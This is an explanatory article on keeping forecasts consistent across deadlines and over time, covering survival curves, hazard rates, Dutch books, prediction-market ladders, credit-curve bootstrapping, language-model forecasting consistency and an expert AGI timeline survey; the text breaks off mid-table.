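# Consistency of forecasts across deadlines and as time passes

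## Two ways to ask when something will happen

Forecasts about the timing of an uncertain event usually answer either a *deadline question* ("will it happen by this date?") with a probability or a *date question* ("when will it happen?") with one or more dates. Someone who gives the chance of an event by 2030, by 2040 and by 2100 has made three statements about a single unknown date. The laws of probability rule out some combinations of those three numbers and restrict how the numbers may change while the event has not happened. Much of the mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, such as the time from a diagnosis to a relapse.

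### One curve, two readings

The unknown date at which the event happens is the *event time*, $T$. It may be next month, or three centuries away, or never. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, write the last case as $T = \infty$. The *cumulative curve* gives, for every date $t$, the probability that the event has happened by then:

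$$F(t) = P(T \le t).$$

The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. The *survival probability*, $S(t) = 1 - F(t)$, is the chance that the event has not happened by $t$. The name fits medicine, where the event is often a death, but the formula also applies to events such as a treaty or an invention.

You answer a deadline question by reading the curve vertically, going up from a date on the horizontal axis to the curve and reading off the probability. You answer a date question by reading it horizontally, going across from a probability on the vertical axis to the curve and then down to the date. The date at 50% is the *median arrival date*. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) has medical examples of both readings. Reading vertically, it estimates that 29% of women with ovarian cancer in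 an Edinburgh study of 825 patients survive five years, so the cumulative curve for death is at 71% at five years. Reading horizontally at 50% for a lung cancer trial, it finds a median time to relapse of 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with chemotherapy added. These curves describe shares of a group of patients, whereas a forecaster's curve for a one-off event describes degrees of belief.

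On the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability and a date question, such as "When will humans land on Mars?", with a whole distribution, which they build from one or more bell curves. The distribution gives a probability for every deadline within its range. Most published forecasts give far less information. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The median puts the chance of this by mid 2028 at 50%, but it doesn't show whether the chance by mid 2027 is 5% or 35%.

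The way the question is asked affects people's answers because they don't have a complete curve in mind beforehand, although in principle both questions describe the same curve. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had participants describe their uncertainty about continuous quantities either by finding values to match fixed probabilities, as in a date question, or by giving probabilities for fixed values, as in a deadline question. Giving probabilities for fixed values did slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and whether the resulting curve rose throughout. Most participants also preferred this method.

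### A running example

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 1 year, 35% within 4 years and 65% within 14. The remaining 35% is the chance that the event happens after year 14 or never.

| Period | Chance that the event falls in it | Cumulative curve at its end | Survival probability at its end | Chance in the period if the event has not happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
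| Year 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Years 2 to 4 | 25% | 35% | 65% | 28% |
| Years 5 to 14 | 30% | 65% | 35% | 46% |
| Later or never | 35% | – | – | – |

The curve rises ten percentage points in the first year, then about eight points a year until year 4, then three points a year until year 14. After that, the forecaster has said only that it stays at 65% or above.

The last column holds *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another. Picture 100 equally likely futures. In 10 of them the event happens in the first year, and in 25 more it happens by the end of year 4. A forecaster who reaches the end of year 1 without the event can strike out the first 10. That leaves 90 futures, and in 25 of these the event arrives by year 4, which is 28%:

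$$P(T \le 4 \mid T > 1) = \frac{F(4) - F(1)}{S(1)} = \frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.28.$$

The chance of getting through all 14 years without the event is the chance of getting through year 1, times the chance of then getting through years 2 to 4, times the chance of then getting through the last ten. That is 0.90 × 0.72 × 0.54, or 35%. The standard method of estimating a survival curve from patient data multiplies probabilities in the same way. In the lung cancer trial, as Clark and colleagues explain, the chance of going 45 days without a relapse is the chance of going 36 days, times the chance that a patient who has gone 36 days goes another nine.

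The example's median must lie between year 4 and year 14, because the curve passes 50% on the way from 35% to 65%. Estimating it more exactly requires an assumption about the years in between. A common one is that the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet, is constant. If it is constant from year 4 to year 14, it is about 6% a year, and the survival probability drops to one half after about 8.2 years. A straight line between the two points would put the median at 9 years, and nothing the forecaster has said favours either figure.

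### What "never" does to an average

In the language of survival analysis, a cumulative curve that levels off below 100% is "improper" or "defective". The label sounds worse than it is. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) treats the matter as one of terminology: the missing probability sits at $T = \infty$, and once it is counted there the total is 100% again. A simple model of such a curve splits the possibilities in two,

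$$S(t) = p + (1 - p)\,S_0(t),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the event never happens and $S_0$ is the survival curve on the supposition that it happens some day.

Any positive value of $p$ makes the mean event time infinite. Even when $p$ is zero, the mean depends heavily on how late the latest outcomes are. Suppose the last 35% of the probability in the running example falls in year 20. Moving it to year 200 adds 63 years to the mean and leaves the median unchanged. This also makes means hard to check. Two forecasts can agree on every date up to some horizon and still have different means, because the means depend on what comes afterwards, and no one can distinguish the two using data that stop at the horizon. Taggart and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no scoring method restricted to such data can reliably reward forecasters for reporting the mean they believe. Medians and other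 percentiles do not have this problem.

If the chance of "never" is above 50%, the curve does not reach 50% at any date, so there is no median date. Higher percentiles can be missing even when the chance of "never" is lower. With a 20% chance of "never", for example, no date has a 90% probability. The question "when will it happen?" is also ambiguous, because it can seem to assume that the event will happen. If 20 of the running example's last 35 percentage points are on "never", the median stays at 8.2 years, but a forecaster with the same beliefs who assumes, without saying so, that the event will happen some day will answer about 5.3 years.

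Forecasters often cannot say how the remaining probability divides between "later" and "never", and they don't need to. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, runs river forecasts that extend 168 hours ahead. One of its systems produces 12 simulations of a river at a time, and the cumulative curve is the share of them that have passed a flood level by a given hour. In more than 87% of cases, at least one simulation stayed below even the minor flood level for the whole week, so the curve stopped short of 100% and did not show whether the river would flood on day eight or not at all that year. Metaculus deals with the same difficulty in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* by telling question writers to leave the range open-ended if there is even a small chance of a value outside it.

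Observation alone does not settle the division either. A patient who has not relapsed when a study closes may be cured or may relapse the following year. According to *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, doctors can look for a survival curve that flattens out above zero and stays flat through a long follow-up. Such a curve requires data from many patients. An event that can happen only once has no such curve, so any estimate of the chance that it never happens has to rest on argument.

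### Three kinds of yes-or-no question

Questions with a yes-or-no answer can look alike and still behave quite differently as time passes.

A deadline question asks whether something will happen *by* a given date. Its probability should fall while nothing happens, because less time is left. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) describes a problem this caused on its crowd-forecasting platform. Foretell had asked whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September. A forecast of 10% made on 1 July, with three months to go, implies much less danger than 10% made on 15 September, with two weeks to go, so averaging the two makes little sense. Since the end date was arbitrary and the platform wanted to measure the general level of risk, it switched to asking about "the next six months", a window that moves forward every month.

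The question "Will it happen *on* this date?" applies to elections, scheduled votes and other events decided on a date already set. A quiet week before an election doesn't reduce a candidate's opportunity to win, so the forecast should not change just because time has passed, though polls and scandals can change it.

The probability that an event will happen *before* some other event can rise, fall or stay the same while neither happens. Take two volcanoes, one with a hazard rate of 6% a year and the other with 2%, both constant. The chance that the more active one erupts first is 6/(6+2), or 75%, and it is still 75% after ten years in which neither has erupted. If pressure is building under the quieter volcano, so that its hazard rate rises, the chance will fall during those years, and if pressure is building under the more active one instead, the chance will rise.

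The wording of a question doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "Will the president still be in office at the end of 2030?" mentions a fixed day, but it is the opposite of "Will the president leave office by the end of 2030?", so its probability should rise as months pass without the president leaving.

### What has to fit with what

Such forecasts face two kinds of constraint. The first applies to forecasts made at the same time for different deadlines. A later deadline cannot have a lower probability than an earlier one, and answers to date questions must lie on the same cumulative probability curve as answers to deadline questions. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 35% chance of happening within four years cannot coherently name year 3 as its median. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "nesting" for the general principle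 that when one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable.

The other family relates forecasts made at different times for the same deadline. The forecaster in the running example gives a 35% chance that the event will happen by year 4. If a year passes and the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened, the forecast for the same calendar date should fall to 28%. A forecaster who still says 35% has either learned something else or abandoned the original curve. Starting lower to correct for this fall in advance would be a mistake, because there was also a 10% chance that the event would happen that year and raise the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 35%. Mathematicians call a sequence a *martingale* if its expected next value, averaged over everything that might happen, equals its present value. *Martingale Foresight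 Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the player's present holdings.

Forecasts about weather or elections can be scored once the outcome is known, and so can some forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers and the general public had mostly expected too little. A median of mid 2028 can't be scored yet, and neither can a probability for 2040 or 2100, but the consistency of such forecasts can be checked on the day they are made.

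Consistency can also be checked when people cannot judge a model's forecasts directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using it for that purpose. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, and people can check this without knowing anything about football. If the model fails, at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, though the check does not show which. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often failed such checks. For instance, they sometimes forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible.

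Language-model forecasters have since become competitive with human experts, but they still contradict themselves. Yuan and colleagues took a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, asked it logically related questions alongside each original one, and trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the answers and reconcile them. This reduced violations of nesting by about 83% and improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, by 9%. Simply adjusting the original probabilities to be consistent removed every violation but improved the score by less than 3%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from working out which conflicting answers had better reasons behind them.

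## Rules linking probabilities for different deadlines

An event that has happened by June has also happened by December, so December's probability must be at least as high as June's. The difference is the chance that the event comes in between. For any two dates $s < t$,

$$F(t) - F(s) = P(s < T \le t) \ge 0.$$

This rule holds for any event, however little the forecaster knows about it, but both forecasts must be about the same event and made at the same time. A forecaster who said in January that an event had a 30% chance of happening by June, and in May that it had a 25% chance of happening by December, has not broken the rule, because they may have learned something in between. If the December question defines the event more strictly than the June question, the two are not nested, even though they may look it.

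### Periods, percentiles and one curve

Any set of deadlines divides the future into periods, as in the running example, with "later or never" after the last deadline. The probabilities of these periods cannot be negative and must add up to one.

For example, traders on the prediction market Polymarket buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens by a stated date, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. In 2026 Polymarket listed contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by 63 different deadlines. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set of contracts a "deadline ladder". On 21 February the contract for 28 February traded at $0.20, the one for 31 March at $0.63 and the one for 31 December at $0.75. The prices therefore implied a 20% chance of a strike in the coming week, 43% in March, 12% in the rest of the year and a 25%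 chance of no strike in 2026. The United States struck Iran on 28 February.

Any list of non-negative period probabilities that adds up to one produces a valid curve of probability by deadline. So for a single event with several deadlines, coherence requires only that the probabilities lie between 0 and 100% and never fall as the deadline gets later.

The same rule applies when forecasters give dates instead of probabilities. The date by which a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance cannot be later than the median (50%) date, which cannot be later than the 90% date. A forecaster who puts the 10% date at 2035 and the median at 2032 has given the event a 50% chance by 2032 but only a 10% chance by 2035.

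When a forecaster gives both probabilities for set deadlines and dates for set probabilities, each deadline answer limits the possible dates. Someone who gives 30% by 2035 and 60% by 2045 must have a median between those two years, a 25% date no later than 2035 and a 90% date no earlier than 2045. Naming 2042 as the 90% date would conflict with the 60% by 2045, even though the deadline answers are consistent with each other and the dates might be too.

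### A bet with a sure gain

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by June and a 25% chance by December, and will buy or sell contracts at those prices. Each contract pays 1 if the event happens by its deadline. An opponent sells the forecaster the June contract for 0.30 and buys the December contract for 0.25, collecting 0.05 upfront.

| When the event happens | Opponent pays on the June contract | Opponent receives on the December contract | Opponent's total gain |
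|---|---|---|---|
| By June | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| July to December | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| After December or never | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The opponent gains at least 0.05 in every case. Philosophers and statisticians call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that June has 25% and December 30%, the opponent can no longer guarantee a profit. The opponent can still collect 0.05 at the start by selling the December contract and buying the June one, but loses 0.95 overall if the event happens between July and December.

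A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti generalises the example. It states that a finite set of forecasts fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book against it exists. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) point out in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that the argument assumes the forecaster regards each stated probability as a fair price for both buying and selling. Real forecasters can decline to bet, but the table still shows that 30% and 25% cannot both be fair prices.

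### How large is a violation?

The obvious measure is the gap, which is five percentage points in the example. With a dozen related questions there may be many gaps, and some measure of the whole set is more useful. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ the number of contracts the opponent buys on it (negative for a sale), and $M_{ij}$ equal 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then

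$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\ \max_i \left| \sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i \right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. The left side is the guaranteed profit. The right side is the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured by the probability that has to move furthest. In the June and December example the opponent trades half a contract of each kind and is sure of 0.025. The nearest coherent pair is 27.5% for both deadlines, which moves each forecast by the same 0.025.

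A strict measure of this kind counts every slip, however small, and forecasters are never perfectly steady. A model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore allow some tolerance. Their opponent trades with an automated market maker that adjusts its prices as trades come in, which keeps the profit finite. For two nested events with probabilities $p$ and $q$ in the wrong order, the guaranteed profit works out at

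$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues fail a pair of forecasts if $V$ is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score of a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. Forecasts of 30% by June and 25% by December score 0.003 and pass. With June at 30%, the pair fails if the December forecast is about 21% or lower. The same five-point gap produces a higher score near zero. Forecasts of 6% by June and 1% by December score 0.022, because their odds differ by a factor of about six.

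They also use a statistical measure, which compares the gap with the noise expected from a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and counts how often the event happens. On that measure, 30% and 25% are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, below the 2.58 they require for a failure.

### Repairing a curve that falls

The usual repair replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest non-decreasing ones, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. Statisticians call the method *isotonic regression*. You go along the deadlines, and wherever a probability is lower than the one before it, you replace both with their average. If the average is now out of order with a neighbour, you add that neighbour to the group and average again. Here is a forecaster with four deadlines, all weighted equally:

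| Deadline | Stated | After the first average | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| June | 30% | 27.5% | 27% |
| December | 25% | 27.5% | 27% |
| Following June | 26% | 26% | 27% |

The repair never increases the forecaster's total squared error across the deadlines, however the event turns out. The outcomes form a non-decreasing sequence of zeros and ones, and moving to the nearest non-decreasing curve brings the forecasts closer to every such sequence. For example, suppose forecasts of 30% for June and 25% for December are both replaced by 27.5%. The total squared error falls from 0.6525 to 0.6013 if the event happens between July and December, but only from 1.0525 to 1.0513 if it happens by June, and from 0.1525 to 0.1513 if it doesn't happen by December.

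Repairing inconsistent forecasts can still make an individual forecast worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least one point at 40% and by at least five points at 50%. The repair sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first one worse, since that forecast was already correct.

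The reasons behind conflicting probabilities may show which of them deserves more trust, which the probabilities alone don't. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from the model they had trained to reconcile conflicting answers, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, no better than the arithmetical repair. They also gave GPT-5.1, without special training, the conflicting forecasts and the rules to reconcile them. It removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

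Another problem with the repaired curve in the table is that it is level from June to the following June, which means the event has no chance of happening in those twelve months. The forecaster almost certainly doesn't believe that. If the forecaster is a person and still available, it is better to show them the conflicting numbers and ask again.

### Language models

Fluri and colleagues' questions about sporting records belonged to a set of 50 about quantities that can only move in one direction, including the number of people who have climbed Everest and the number of new medicines approved. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast each quantity for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and compared the order of the five answers with the order of the years. They scored the answers from 0 for the right order to 1 for the exact reverse, and called anything above 0.2 a strong violation.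 Swapping the answers for two neighbouring years scores 0.05, so answers with a strong violation are far out of order. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of questions and GPT-4 on 16%. The forecasts were of amounts, not probabilities, so the experiment tested something closely related to the deadline rule but did not test the rule directly.

Paleka and colleagues built pairs of nested yes-or-no questions and asked the model for a probability for each question separately. Even with the tolerance described above, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gave inconsistent probabilities for 27% of pairs from forecasting websites and 18% of pairs from news articles.

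Models tend to contradict themselves less when they see the related questions together. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events and added logically related ones, including pairs with a lower and a higher threshold. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions within one chat, the rate across all the rules fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4. They had only ten sets for each rule. Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with forecasts of stock returns. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself when they asked about 14 related events one at a time, but hardly at all when they asked about all 14 in a single query. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on nested outcomes of the same event and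 also reports that most did very well.

These results suggest that the models can apply the rule but don't use the same probability curve in every conversation. Someone who asks about 2030 today and 2040 tomorrow in a fresh chat may get inconsistent probabilities. In the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, adding an irrelevant note that the user's phone battery was at 70% significantly increased the contradictions.

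Some of the inconsistency comes from random variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer chains of nested questions, not all of them about deadlines. Its probability for the narrower event exceeded its probability for the next broader event by 1.9 percentage points on average, counting pairs in the right order as zero. Averaging ten runs of every question cut this by about half. Averaging did much less for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time and so usually repeated the same inconsistencies.

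### Prediction markets

When a later deadline trades below an earlier one in a prediction market, anyone with an account can bet against the discrepancy. Fan and colleagues collected 338 deadline ladders on geopolitical conflicts from Polymarket and compared the prices within each ladder day by day. A later deadline traded more than two cents below an earlier one in only 0.6% of 12,573 daily snapshots, or about 75. Some of these may not have offered a real opportunity, because the prices came from the latest trades, which could be up to three days old.

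The obvious explanation is that traders who spot a misordered pair buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one until the prices are back in order. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that Polymarket traders made about 40 million dollars from inconsistent prices of all kinds, within single markets and between related ones. Nobody makes money this way by correcting the answers of a language model or a survey respondent.

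### Why the rule is weak

Breaking the rule is a mistake, but following it doesn't show that a forecaster has thought about the dates. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 20% by 2100 follows the rule, because the probability never falls, and no opponent can construct a sure gain against these forecasts. Yet they imply that the event has no chance of happening in the seventy years after 2030. Few people would intend that, but many come close to it by giving nearly the same probability for a short period and a long one. The rule sets no minimum or maximum for the increase between two deadlines, so it also allows a jump from 1% to 99% in a year. Catching such cases requires checking the size of each increase, for instance by calculating the yearly rates it implies.

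Random guesses often satisfy the rule that an event's probability can't fall as the deadline moves later. Two probabilities picked at random are in the right order half the time, three are one time in six, and five are one time in 120, so asking about five deadlines is a much better test than asking about two.

Results with language models also suggest that the nesting rule is a fairly weak test of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared how badly various models broke each rule with their accuracy. For nested events, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.51 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.21 on questions from news articles. For the rule that ties a conditional probability to the probability of both events happening, it was 0.92 and 0.71. That rule is an equation, so a forecaster can break it by erring in either direction, but can break the nesting rule in only one. Andrews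 and Sarkar found that the more coherent of their 15 models were generally more accurate, but they tested many related events at once, including events whose probabilities had to add up exactly. They also note that a perfectly coherent forecaster can make absurd forecasts, such as being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

The Polymarket ladders were almost always in order but predicted dates poorly. Using prices from one day before each of 50 events, Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's implied date. For eight events, no deadline was priced that high. For the other 42, the implied date fell a median of 18 days after the event and was within three days of it in only 11 cases.

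## Reading yearly rates out of a set of deadline forecasts

The hazard rate adjusts the rise in probability between two deadlines for the length of the period and for the chance that the event has not happened by the first deadline. The length matters because a rise of ten percentage points in one year is faster than the same rise over a decade. The starting point matters because a rise from 80% to 90% covers half of the cases in which the event had not yet happened, while a rise from 0% to 10% covers only a tenth of them.

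### From the hazard rate to the survival probability

Take a short stretch of time, of length $\Delta$, just after the date $t$. The hazard rate is the chance that the event falls in that stretch, given that it has not happened before, divided by the length of the stretch as the stretch shrinks towards zero:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t < T \le t + \Delta \mid T > t)}{\Delta} = \frac{F'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

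Here $F'(t)$ is the slope of the cumulative curve. Since $S(t) = 1 - F(t)$, the survival probability falls exactly as fast as the cumulative curve rises, so $h(t) = -S'(t)/S(t)$. That is the slope of $-\ln S(t)$. The survival probability starts at 1, whose logarithm is zero, so adding up the hazard from now until $t$ gives $-\ln S(t)$, and therefore

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

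The integral is called the *accumulated hazard*. The exponential comes from splitting the running example's chain of conditional probabilities into very short time steps. The chance that the event doesn't happen in a step of length $\Delta$ is $1 - h\Delta$, which is almost exactly $e^{-h\Delta}$, and multiplying these chances together adds their exponents.

A hazard rate differs from a probability. A constant rate of 0.105 a year gives a 10% chance of the event within a year, because $1 - e^{-0.105} = 0.10$. The rate and the one-year probability are close when the rate is low and differ more as it grows. A rate of 0.5 a year gives a 39% chance within the year, and a rate of 2 gives 86%.

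If a forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening, the implied hazard rate must fall towards zero in the long run, even if it rises for decades first. If the rate instead stayed at any fixed level above zero, the accumulated hazard would grow without limit and the event would be certain to happen eventually. A 20% chance of "never", for example, limits the accumulated hazard over all future time to $-\ln 0.20$, or 1.61.

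### The rate between two deadlines

Suppose you have probabilities for two deadlines, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Subtract each from one to get the survival probabilities, divide the earlier by the later, take the natural logarithm, and divide by the number of years between the deadlines:

$$h = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\,\ln\frac{S(t_1)}{S(t_2)}.$$

For the running example (10% within 1 year, 35% within 4 and 65% within 14) this gives:

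| Period | Survival at start | Survival at end | Log of the ratio | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Years 2 to 4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 3 | 0.108 |
| Years 5 to 14 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.619 | 10 | 0.062 |

The sequence of rates is the forecast's *term structure*. Each rate is the exact average of the hazard rate over its period, whether or not the hazard rate is constant within that period.

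The cumulative curve climbs more slowly in years 2 to 4 than in year 1, but the yearly rate is no lower, because it counts only the futures in which the event has not yet happened, and there are fewer of those after year 1. The difference between 0.105 and 0.108 is not meaningful. If the forecaster had said 34% by year 4 instead of 35%, the rate for years 2 to 4 would have been 0.103. But the drop in the rate after year 4 is too large to be explained by rounding. To keep the rate at 0.108 until year 14, the forecaster would have had to say 78% instead of 65%.

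If the event has not happened before year 5, it has a 46% chance of happening in years 5 to 14, which is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 6.0%. Dividing 46% by ten gives 4.6% a year, which is too low. A 4.6% chance repeated for ten years gives a total chance of only about 38%, because each year's chance applies only if the event has not already happened.

### The same calculation in credit markets

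Financial firms calculate yearly rates this way every day to estimate the chances of bankruptcy implied by market prices. They usually use the prices of *credit default swaps*, a form of insurance against a company defaulting on its debts. The buyer pays a yearly premium, known as the spread, until the contract ends or the company defaults. If the company defaults first, the seller covers the loss. Contracts on the same company run for different numbers of years, so their prices resemble a set of deadline forecasts.

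*Credit Curve Bootstrapping* describes the procedure for contracts of one, three, five and seven years. The one-year spread fixes the default rate for the first year. With that rate held in place, the three-year spread fixes the rate for years 2 and 3, and so on up the ladder. Ignoring interest, and treating the premium as a continuous payment, each step solves

$$s \int_0^{t} S(u)\,du = (1 - R)\,F(t),$$

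where $s$ is the spread on a contract of length $t$ and $R$ is the *recovery rate*, the share of the debt that lenders get back after a default. The left side is what the buyer can expect to pay and the right side is what the seller can expect to pay out.

Mbaye and Vrins (2019), in *Affine term-structure models*, give the spreads for the carmaker Ford on 12 November 2018 and assume a recovery rate of 40%. Solving the equation one contract at a time produces these rates:

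| Contract length | Spread per year | Default rate since the previous contract's end | Implied chance of default by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 years | 1.37% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 5 years | 1.92% | 4.7% | 15% |
| 7 years | 2.68% | 8.3% | 28% |
| 10 years | 2.81% | 5.4% | 39% |

The spread rises at every step, but the yearly rate peaks in years 6 and 7 and then falls. A ten-year spread is a kind of average over all ten years, so it can keep rising after the yearly rate starts to fall.

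Ford's spread includes extra pay that investors want for bearing losses that tend to arrive in bad times, so the 39% chance of default within ten years can't be read as what traders believed. Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that the price of a seven-year A-rated bond implied an average default probability almost ten times the historical one. The calculation also assumes a recovery rate. If lenders expected to get back 70% of Ford's debt instead of 40%, the same one-year spread would imply twice the default rate, because each default would cost the seller half as much.

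Neither problem arises when a forecaster states probabilities directly. The arithmetic is also easier, because each stated probability is a point on the cumulative curve. A spread depends on the whole curve up to the end of the contract, because the premiums stop at default. Even the probabilities inferred for the contract dates therefore depend slightly on what one assumes about the years in between.

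### The expert panel's forecast for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens before 2100.

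Under the definition, the system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave the first part an 80% chance. For the second part, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These are conditional probabilities, so the overall chance by each date is the median answer times 0.80. The rates below use 2026 as the starting year.

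| Date | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by then | Survival probability | Rate per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 80% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 2.0% |

Reading "by 2039" as the start rather than the end of that year changes each yearly rate by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

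The "2050" in the summary is the median date only among futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Over all futures, experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. At a rate of 2.7% a year, the survival probability takes $\ln(0.60/0.50)/0.027$, or 6.7 years, to fall from 60% to 50%, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The upper quartile moves much further, from 2065 to about 2089.

Forgetting the multiplication also distorts the yearly rates. Applied directly to the conditional answers, the recipe gives 2.2% a year until 2039, then 3.7%, then 4.6%, and it fails after 2065 because the last survival probability is zero. The risk seems to accelerate without limit as 2100 approaches only because the conditional answers assume that the event will happen before 2100. If AGI had not arrived by 2095, someone who knew it would arrive by 2100 would expect it very soon, but nobody will have that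 knowledge.

Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. This implies a 40% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2100. They gave no probability for the years in between, so their unconditional median is about 2056 if the rate is constant over those 53 years, or 2060 if the cumulative probability rises in a straight line.

There is a further difficulty with both groups. The 80% is the median of one set of answers and the 2050 is the median of another, and there may be no expert who gave both. Imagine a panel of three:

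| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Conditional median | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 75% |
| Ben | 80% | 2070 | 20% |
| Chloe | 30% | 2050 | 15% |

The median of the first column is 80% and the median of the second is 2050, which together suggest a 40% chance by 2050. However, the median panelist gives 20%, and no one gives a figure close to 40%. Real panels are larger and probably less extreme, but adding panelists does not by itself shrink the error, which depends on how the two answers are related across people.

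It is better to build a curve for each person first and then summarise the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and recommends showing the band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. Without the individual answers, the rates in the table describe only the panel's published summary, so they and the "about 2057" date are a rough guide to what a typical expert believes.

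### What happens between the deadlines

The dates and probabilities between two deadlines depend on the method used to fill the gap. Cousin and Niang (2014), in *On the Range of Admissible Term Structures*, call the methods that financial firms use "somehow arbitrary" and work out how far the answers could differ. Because a cumulative probability never falls, its curve between two known points must stay inside the rectangle that has those points at opposite corners. For the AGI forecast, one such rectangle spans 2050 to 2065 and 40% to 60%. The median could therefore be as early as 2050, if nearly all of the 20 percentage points fell at the start of the period, or as late as 2065, if they fell at the end.

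Those extremes require all the probability to fall within a few months, which hardly anyone would believe without a special reason. The choice among milder assumptions matters less. *Bootstrapping default probability curves*, by Luo, compares three that are used for credit contracts. The first keeps the hazard rate constant between contract dates, the second keeps the density constant, so that the cumulative curve is a straight line, and the third interpolates the spreads. Mbaye and Vrins fitted a hazard rate that follows connected straight lines to the Ford data and found survival probabilities very similar to those from constant rates.

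The table below shows the same kind of test on the experts' AGI forecast. A rate that moves in straight lines needs a starting value, which the survey doesn't include, so the table shows results for two possible values.

| Assumption between deadlines | Median | Chance by 2080 | Rate around 2050 |
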